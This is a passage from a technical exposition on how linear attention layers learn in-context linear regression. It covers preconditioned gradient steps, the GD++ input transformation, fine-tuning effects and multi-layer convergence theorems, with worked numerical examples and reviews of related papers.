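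The effect is much milder if only the hidden vectors repeat and each prompt has new inputs. A single linear layer can't store a list of 128 vectors and look up the one that fits. It can learn only a few averages over the hidden vectors, mainly the average of wwᵀ. For 128 standard normal vectors, the entries of this average differ from those of the identity by about 0.1. The hidden vectors also have a small nonzero mean, which moves u and b slightly away from zero.

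### Tasks confined to a subspace

Hidden vectors may also share a structure, for example if they all lie in an r-dimensional subspace of the d input dimensions. With standard normal inputs, no noise and unlimited training data, the best preconditioner is zero outside the subspace. Inside it, the step size is

η = n/(n + r + 1).

This is the usual formula with r in place of d, because the layer can discard the errors of (1/n)Xy in all other directions. For n = d = 10 and r = 2, the step size is 0.77 instead of 0.476. If the hidden vectors are scaled to have the same average squared length as before, the loss falls from 5.24 to 2.31. But on ordinary tasks, where w comes from N(0, I), the specialised layer's loss is 9.41, barely better than always predicting zero.

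Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, analyse such tasks when training data are limited. Their training set contains a limited number of distinct hidden vectors, which recur with new inputs and noisy outputs. They let the dimension, the prompt length, the rank and the number of tasks all grow together. For long prompts, they find that the learned preconditioner is a projection onto the subspace plus random errors of two kinds:

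- **Inside the subspace.** These errors matter less for prompts that resemble the stored tasks.
- **Outside the subspace.** These errors affect the prediction when (1/n)Xy has a component there, as it does for tasks with a different structure.

Both errors grow without limit as the number of training prompts falls towards d², the number of entries in the matrix. In ten dimensions d² is 100, so 128 fixed prompts are barely enough.

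For tasks outside the subspace, the second error also increases with prompt length, because in a long training prompt (1/n)Xy lies almost entirely within the subspace. The training loss then hardly depends on the remaining entries of the preconditioner, so it does little to keep them small.

Takanami and colleagues derive these formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step, and their simulations agree closely with the predictions. They reduce the layer to its d × d matrix from the outset, which assumes that u and b are zero. Under that assumption, the layer always takes a preconditioned gradient step from zero, however noisy the preconditioner. We therefore can't use this theory to determine whether u and b stay small when training tasks are scarce.

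### Fine-tuning on one task

In all these cases the prompt contains examples. Developers often fine-tune a model to answer without any, to avoid long prompts, and this trains the weights for a very different task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) study this kind of fine-tuning in a linear attention layer that has already learned in-context regression. They train the layer to predict outputs for a single hidden vector w_t from the query alone.

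Their tokens have an extra entry that always equals 1, and the query token counts in the sum. Without examples, the query is the only token, so the prediction is

ŷ = (u·x_query)(k + x_queryᵀMx_query),

where k is the entry of W_KQ that multiplies the constants. Before fine-tuning, u = 0 and the layer answers zero. To predict w_t·x_query exactly, it needs ku = w_t, and the quadratic term has to vanish. Full fine-tuning therefore moves u and k away from zero and removes the block M that matched context inputs with the query.

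Fine-tuning the layer on a single task w_t, with no examples in the prompt, destroys in-context learning. When the prompt contains examples again, the layer gives every token the same weight regardless of its input, and the average of u·x_i + c y_i tends to zero as the prompt grows. So with many examples the layer does as badly as one that always answers zero, even on w_t. It no longer implements a gradient step for any starting point or preconditioner.

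Lee and colleagues instead freeze W_KQ and train only W_PV. If M is the inverse of the input covariance, the prediction without examples is u·x_query times a random number that averages d. The best choice is u = w_t/(d + 4), which removes most of the error on the target task. The corner entry c has no effect on prompts without examples, so it can keep the value required for in-context prediction. Also training on prompts that contain examples of the target task would change c slightly.

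The following errors are for d = 5. They exclude the output noise, and 1 is the error of always answering zero.

| Training | w_t, no examples | w_t, many examples | −w_t, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| all entries | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| W_PV only | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| W_PV only, with examples too | 0.22 | 0 | 0.049 |

The third row resembles a gradient step from w_t, but such a step would need u = −c w_t, so that examples from a new task could correct the starting guess. Here u has the opposite sign, and with many examples the layer predicts (cw + w_t/(d + 4))·x_query. This is a preconditioned step from zero plus a small, permanent term that shifts predictions towards the old task. In the last row, c shrinks to (d + 3)/(d + 4) so that the two parts sum to exactly w_t when w = w_t, which makes the shift more harmful on other tasks.

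Lee and colleagues ran experiments with five dimensions and 20 training pairs, and the errors of the trained layers closely followed these formulas. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, on humanities questions from the MMLU benchmark. Full fine-tuning improved the model's accuracy when the prompt contained no examples but lowered it when the prompt contained seven. Training only the value matrices preserved the seven-example accuracy. These accuracies follow the same pattern as the linear layer's errors, but they don't establish that the language model's attention weights changed in the same way.

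## Trained weights in networks of several layers

A language model has dozens of attention layers, so a match in one layer would be little help in understanding deeper networks if stacked layers learned something else. Stacking L copies of the construction performs L steps of gradient descent. Trained networks with L layers predict better than those L steps do. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the improvement to one extra block in the weights, which changes the inputs from layer to layer.

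### L layers, L gradient steps

Suppose that w_0 = 0 and the sums exclude the query. As shown earlier, the first hand-built layer replaces each context output y_j with the remaining error r_j = y_j − w_1·x_j, where w_1 is the estimate after one step. The second layer, with step size η_2, computes its gradient from these errors, since (1/n) Σ_i r_i x_i = −∇L(w_1), and changes the entry to y_j − w_2·x_j. After L layers the query's slot holds −w_L·x_query, and flipping the sign gives the prediction.

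Without noise, each step multiplies the error of the estimate by a matrix:

w − w_L = (I − (η_L/n)XXᵀ) ⋯ (I − (η_1/n)XXᵀ) w.

Along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue λ, each layer l multiplies the error by 1 − η_l λ/n. This factor is zero when η_l = n/λ, so each layer can remove the error at one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues differ from prompt to prompt while the step sizes stay fixed, so the best step sizes are a compromise across prompts.

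For large n and d, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the eigenvalues of XXᵀ spread out, and the best compromise can be calculated from it. With r = n/d, the best L plain steps leave a share

1/(1 + r + r² + … + r^L)

of the loss from always answering zero. For L = 1 this is d/(n + d), close to the exact value of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) for one layer and normal inputs. For n = d it is 1/(L + 1), so five layers would still leave a sixth of the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a five-layer network with n = d = 10, and its loss came close to zero.

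### The extra block

In the one-layer construction, the upper left block of W_PV is zero, so the inputs stay as they were. Von Oswald and colleagues put a multiple of the identity there. With w_0 = 0 and the factor 1/n in front of the layer's update, the matrices are

W_K = W_Q = [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ]

W_V = [ I, 0 ; 0, −1 ]

P = [ −nγI, 0 ; 0, η ]

The value of context pair i is now (x_i, −y_i), and the update of token j is

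x_j ← x_j − γ Σ_i x_i (x_i·x_j) = (I − γXXᵀ) x_j

y_j ← y_j − (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j).

The second line is the usual gradient step. The first transforms every input, including the query. This is GD++. (The paper's appendix puts 1/n inside P and prints the corner as η/N_y, where N_y is the number of outputs, but the update needs η/n there.)

The transformation doesn't affect the gradient step in its own layer, because both use the old inputs. The next layer sees H x_i in place of x_i, with H = I − γXXᵀ. It therefore works with HXXᵀH instead of XXᵀ. H has the same eigenvectors as XXᵀ, with eigenvalues 1 − γλ, so each eigenvalue λ becomes

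λ(1 − γλ)².

In the original coordinates, the second layer takes a gradient step with preconditioner η_2 H². This preconditioner depends on the prompt, which a single layer's preconditioner can't do.

The two context inputs of the earlier worked example, (1, 0) and (1, 1), show the effect. Here XXᵀ is [ 2, 1 ; 1, 1 ], with eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38. With γ = 0.2, H is [ 0.6, −0.2 ; −0.2, 0.8 ] and the inputs become (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Their cosine similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.26. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ become 0.59 and 0.33, so their ratio falls from 6.9 to 1.8.

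This ratio, the condition number κ, limits how much one step can reduce the error. A step size chosen to shrink the errors along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues equally leaves a fraction (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of each. On the original inputs the second step would leave 75% of the error, and on the transformed inputs it leaves 29%. The best step size also rises, from 1.33 to 4.35, because the transformed inputs are shorter.

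Repeating the transformation compounds the gain. Each layer's new eigenvalue is a cubic polynomial in the previous one, so the error after L layers of GD++ is a polynomial in λ of degree (3^L − 1)/2, while L plain steps give degree L. The following table gives shares of the loss for large n = d. The last column is the lowest share that any polynomial of degree (3^L − 1)/2 can reach, which GD++ generally can't match because it has too few free parameters.

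| Layers | Plain steps | Degree for GD++ | Lower limit at that degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 13 | 7% |
| 5 | 17% | 121 | 0.8% |

Five plain steps therefore can't explain a loss near zero, but five steps of GD++ might.

### The values of γ in trained weights

Von Oswald and colleagues read the trained value of γ from the weights of two-layer networks that apply the same layer twice. They also recorded the smallest and largest eigenvalues of XXᵀ across 10,000 tasks. The last column below is calculated from their numbers.

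| Context pairs n | Pooled eigenvalues | Ratio | Trained γ | Bound on the ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0 to 4.6 | – | 0.179 | – |
| 25 | 0.097 to 7.712 | 80 | 0.099 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.666 to 10.845 | 16 | 0.056 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.870 to 17.196 | 6.0 | 0.029 | 2.1 |

The function λ(1 − γλ)² rises from zero to a maximum of 4/(27γ) at λ = 1/(3γ), then falls back to zero at λ = 1/γ. For n = 25, with γ = 0.099, the maximum is 1.50, at λ = 3.37. The smallest eigenvalue, 0.097, becomes 0.095, and the largest, 7.712, becomes 0.43. All the transformed eigenvalues therefore lie between 0.095 and 1.50, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is at most 1.50/0.095, or about 16.

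The pooled range combines different prompts, and a single prompt usually has a smaller ratio, but the pooled range is the relevant one for a step size used for every prompt. Training minimises the average loss, so the trained γ need not minimise this bound exactly. For n = 25 the bound is lowest at γ ≈ 0.115, a little above the trained value. Von Oswald and colleagues note the same small discrepancy and attribute it to the distribution of eigenvalues, which the bound does not take into account.

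If γ were 1/λ for some eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ, the transformation would erase the inputs in that direction, and later layers would have no information about it. The trained values avoid this, since 1/γ lies above the largest eigenvalue in all four cases. For n = 25, for example, 1/γ is 10.1. The trained γ also falls nearly in proportion to 1/n, as expected, because γ multiplies XXᵀ, whose eigenvalues grow with n.

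The absolute values depend on the scale of the inputs. The recorded eigenvalues again suggest that the inputs ran from −½ to ½. If so, the corresponding γ for inputs between −1 and 1 would be a quarter as large.

### One layer applied repeatedly

The best evidence from weights in deeper networks comes from networks that apply one layer several times, which von Oswald and colleagues call recurrent. As a two-layer version trained, its predictions first came to resemble those of two steps of plain gradient descent. As the loss fell further, they moved away from plain gradient descent and ended up aligned with GD++, both on the training tasks and on inputs from a wider range.

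The trained weights also match those of GD++. A heat map for a three-pass network shows a uniform diagonal in the input block of W_KQ, as for a single layer, and a second uniform diagonal in the upper left block of W_PV. The corner of W_PV has a separate value that sets the step size. After the usual correction by one number, von Oswald and colleagues could average the trained products with those of GD++ without raising the loss, both for two passes and for ten.

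This match covers more of the weights than the one-layer match, because all 242 entries of W_KQ and W_PV can affect the prediction when the layer is applied twice. GD++ sets 221 of these entries to zero. Once the shared scale is fixed, the other 21 depend on only two free values, η and γ.

As before, the zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because training started from very small weights. This objection doesn't apply to the second diagonal. Its ten entries, which a single layer never uses, grew to the same value, in the direction that improves the next pass.

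A reused layer applies the same γ each time, even when a different value would work better. After the first transformation for n = 25, the eigenvalues lie between 0.095 and 1.50, far below 1/γ = 10.1. A second transformation with the same γ reduces the bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest only from 16 to about 12, whereas γ = 0.5 would reduce it to 3.4. Separate layers can use different values of γ, and in the experiments a network with five different layers did better than one layer applied ten times.

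### Five different layers

For the five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues fitted a version of GD++ with a separate η and γ for each layer. Only nine of these ten numbers affect the predictions, because the inputs aren't used after the last layer. On the training distribution, the trained network's predictions and fitted vectors matched those of this version almost perfectly. A 12-layer network with four heads and MLPs also behaved much like 12 steps of GD++.

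In the same test on the five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues corrected the scale and averaged the trained weights with those of GD++. The loss usually rose, and the averaging worked only for some random seeds. They suspect that the correction is too simple, because scalings in one layer affect the others.

That explanation is plausible. For instance, two plain layers can swap their step sizes without changing any prediction, but averaging the two versions changes the predictions. If (1/n)XXᵀ has eigenvalues 1 and ½, steps of sizes 1 and 2 fit the prompt exactly in either order, but averaging the two orders gives two steps of size 1.5, which leave 25% of the error at the first eigenvalue and 6% at the second.

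A second source of ambiguity is only approximate. In a long prompt, XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, so I − γXXᵀ mainly shortens the inputs, and a larger step in the next layer can compensate. If λ is the common eigenvalue of XXᵀ and λ/n = 1, a step of size 1 without shortening has the same effect as a step of size 4 after halving the inputs (γλ = ½). Averaging these two settings gives a step of size 2.5 with γλ = ¼, so the effective step is 2.5 · (¾)² ≈ 1.41 instead of 1. This leaves about a sixth of the squared error that the step should have removed.

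The averaging test is also stricter here than for one layer, because a small increase stands out when the loss is near zero.

Symmetries can't explain all of the difference between the five-layer network's weights and those of its fitted GD++. An exact symmetry leaves the predictions unchanged on every prompt, but the two models' predictions differed on inputs far outside the training range. The plots probably understate this difference, because von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token entries in both models to between −10 and 10 after each layer.

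Even so, two networks can compute different functions with the same kind of algorithm. The error of a five-layer GD++ is a polynomial of degree 121, and two such polynomials can agree closely on one range and diverge quickly outside it. Slightly different step sizes might be enough to cause this. The failed averaging is therefore poor evidence that the algorithms differ, and we can't infer much about particular weights from the agreement in behaviour. To test whether the algorithms differ, one would need to correct for all the ways of dividing the same computation, or directly inspect the blocks that GD++ sets to zero.

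### What the multi-layer theorems cover

Ahn and colleagues approached deeper networks by restricting the weights. In their Theorems 2 and 3, layer l has

W_PV = [ 0, 0 ; 0, 1 ] and W_KQ = −[ A_l, 0 ; 0, 0 ],

so only the d × d matrix A_l can change. Such a stack takes L preconditioned gradient steps and never alters its inputs. Theorem 4 also allows a d × d matrix B_l in the upper left block of W_PV, which makes GD++ possible.

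| Theorem | Layers | Trainable blocks | Inputs; hidden vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | A_l, symmetric | N(0, I); N(0, I) | some global minimum in this family has both A_l diagonal |
| 3 | any number | A_l | N(0, Σ); N(0, Σ⁻¹) | critical points, in effect, with A_l = a_l Σ⁻¹ |
| 4 | any number | A_l and B_l | N(0, Σ); N(0, Σ⁻¹) | critical points, in effect, with A_l = a_l Σ⁻¹ and B_l = b_l I |

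Only Theorem 2 concerns a global minimum, and only among stacks with symmetric matrices that leave the inputs unchanged. It also doesn't show that the best steps are those of plain gradient descent, because a diagonal matrix may have a different step size for each coordinate. The tasks look the same after any rotation R, so replacing both matrices A_l by RA_lRᵀ would give the same loss. Unless the diagonal entries are all equal, the best weights would therefore form a family, and most of its members would not be diagonal.

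Theorems 3 and 4 are about critical points. They show that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero within the stated family, though Ahn and colleagues note that it may never be exactly zero. They don't show that the loss is lowest there, and they prove that other critical points can exist. With Σ = I, the family in Theorem 4 is GD++ up to the choice of step sizes, so GD++ is a possible outcome of training.

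For Σ = I, symmetry explains most of Theorem 3. If every A_l is a multiple of the identity, rotating the tasks changes neither the matrices nor the loss. Rotations therefore leave the gradient unchanged, so each of its matrices is also a multiple of the identity. Since the gradient has no component outside this family of weights, the best weights within the family are a critical point of the full problem. This argument doesn't rule out a lower loss outside the family.

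Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, gives an example where weights outside the family are better. He studies two layers that share one matrix A, with d = 2, standard normal data and untransformed inputs. For n < 15, the best A is a multiple of the identity. From n = 15 on, there are exactly two best matrices,

[ a, k ; −k, a ] and [ a, −k ; k, a ],

with k nonzero. The best multiple of the identity is still a critical point, but it has become a saddle, from which the loss falls as soon as k moves away from zero.

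The extra part rotates the gradient as well as scaling it, which can help two identical layers fit a prompt. In the earlier prompt, (1/n)XXᵀ has eigenvalues 1 and ½. Two plain steps of equal size can't remove both errors, and the best step size, η = 4/3, leaves 11% of each. With a = 4/3 and k = 0.471, the matrix I − (1/n)AᵀXXᵀ is nonzero but its square is zero, so the second step cancels the error left by the first and the two layers fit the prompt perfectly. Layers with separate weights don't need the rotation, because they can take steps of sizes 1 and 2.

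Ott also found the rotation numerically in five dimensions with six layers, where it appeared at n = 10. A formula he fitted to such runs gives a threshold of about 76 pairs for d = 10 and two layers, far more than the ten that von Oswald and colleagues used in most experiments. His proof doesn't cover layers that also transform their inputs, but it shows that a critical point with the expected symmetry need not be a minimum. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training reaches the weights in Theorems 3 and 4.

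### Three layers trained from random matrices

Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks with d = 5. The inputs had covariance Σ with eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 1, and the hidden vectors came from N(0, Σ⁻¹). They averaged the results over five runs, choosing new random directions for the eigenvectors of Σ in each.

To measure how far a matrix M is from a multiple of the identity, they used

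Dist(M, I) = min_α ‖M − αI‖ / ‖M‖,

with the same matrix norm as before. The distance is 0 for a multiple of the identity and about 0.98 for a typical random 5 × 5 matrix. If A_l is proportional to Σ⁻¹, then Σ^(1/2) A_l Σ^(1/2) is a multiple of the identity and has distance 0. The matrix A_l itself would be at a distance of 0.78, a value that follows from the eigenvalues of Σ.

In the test of Theorem 3, with n = 20 and only the three A_l trainable, the first distance fell towards zero in every layer. The distance of A_l itself stayed roughly constant, so the layers did not learn plain gradient steps. Ahn and colleagues plot the distances but give no final values. Their heat maps of the three rescaled matrices also show nearly uniform diagonals.

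This experiment avoids one weakness of the one-layer comparison. The matrices A_l started as random normal matrices, with off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones, so training had to remove a clearly wrong pattern. But the restriction fixes every other block at its value in the construction, so the experiment tests only which preconditioner training finds. It doesn't test whether a free network would use the other blocks.

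The loss also fell almost to zero, which Ahn and colleagues take as a sign that the weights are a global minimum. When n and d are large and n = 4d, the best three preconditioned steps leave 1/85 of the initial loss, or 1.2%, and they probably leave somewhat more in five dimensions. Weights with a loss this low can't be improved much, but different weights might do about as well.

The test of Theorem 4 used n = 10 and also trained B_0 and B_1, the blocks that transform the inputs in the first two layers. B_2, in the last layer, has no effect. B_0 and B_1 came close to multiples of the identity, with no factor of Σ⁻¹, in agreement with the theorem. The A_l again approached multiples of Σ⁻¹, and their size grew from the first layer to the last. As in the small example with γ = 0.2, transformed inputs are shorter and better conditioned, so later layers can take larger steps. The A_l grew less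 across layers in the first experiment, where the inputs stayed the same.

These results and those from the recurrent networks are good evidence that training produces GD++ when few other solutions are possible. They don't establish what five unrestricted layers learn.

### Update rules beyond GD++

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* describes a larger set of rules that includes GD++. It first shows that if the query stays out of the sums, any stack of linear attention layers predicts a linear function of the query, whatever its weights and depth. Only the coefficients of that function can depend on the prompt in a complicated way. Fitting a linear model to each prompt is therefore no evidence that a trained stack does gradient descent. That evidence has to come from how the coefficients change between layers.

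If W_KQ and W_PV are diagonal and treat all input coordinates alike, four numbers describe a layer:

x_i ← x_i + ω_xx XXᵀx_i + ω_xy y_i Σ_j y_j x_j

y_i ← y_i + ω_yx (Σ_j y_j x_j)·x_i + ω_yy y_i Σ_j y_j²

Here x_i and y_i are the token's current entries, which after the first layer are no longer the original pair. GD++ has ω_xx = −γ, ω_yx = −η/n and the other two equal to zero. In a single head, a nonzero corner entry in W_KQ makes those other two nonzero.

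With this set of rules, *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* also gives a reason for the speed of GD++. With suitable weights, the number of layers needed for an error of ε grows only as log κ + log log(1/ε), a rate typical of Newton's method, though this result doesn't establish that training finds such weights. The double logarithm follows from the eigenvalue formula. The function λ(1 − γλ)² is flat near its maximum at λ = 1/(3γ), so an eigenvalue 10% away from that point ends up only about 0.75% below the maximum. If the next layer's γ is chosen to put the maximum near the new eigenvalues, the deviation drops below 0.01%. Each layer roughly doubles the number of correct digits, and one gradient step then finishes the fit.

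The experiments changed the task so that GD++ would no longer be good enough. Every prompt had 20 pairs in ten dimensions and its own noise level, which the network wasn't given. The best method is then ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the noise level, so the network has to estimate that level from the examples. GD++ can't do this because, for given inputs, its prediction is linear in the outputs. Doubling every output doubles the prediction, whether the outputs are large because of the signal or the noise. Networks restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all prompts.

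Networks with diagonal matrices did much better with three or more layers. The only entry they have that GD++ lacks is the corner of W_KQ, so training must have made use of it. The two terms that it adds both respond to noise:

- A negative ω_yy shrinks the outputs in proportion to Σ_j y_j², so noisier prompts get smaller predictions. Ridge regression does the same in long prompts, where it multiplies the least-squares estimate by about n/(n + σ²).
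- A negative ω_xy changes the inputs so that the next gradient step is smaller when the examples fit a linear model badly. This is similar to stopping gradient descent early on noisy data.

Unrestricted networks learned similar weights. In a four-layer network trained on prompts with a noise standard deviation of 1 or 3, both products look strongly diagonal in the heat maps for every layer, possibly with a low-rank part as well. It is unclear how much that part matters. When the noise level varied continuously, full and diagonal networks had nearly the same loss. With only the two levels, the full network did better on those levels and worse on others, so its off-diagonal entries may contain something specific to the training set. The diagonal networks may also have got stuck in a poor local minimum.

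In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to a broader task. They trained a network of linear attention layers to fill in a missing block of a low-rank matrix, whose rows are all combinations of a few underlying rows. The missing block could be a single number, as in regression, or part of a kernel matrix, which holds the similarities between pairs of data points. By expanding the trained layers algebraically, they found the same update rule whether the layers had access to all the data, the rank of their updates was limited, or the computation was distributed. The rule has no parameters that depend on the task. They proved that it converges at second order when all the data are available, a fast kind of convergence that GD++ can also achieve.
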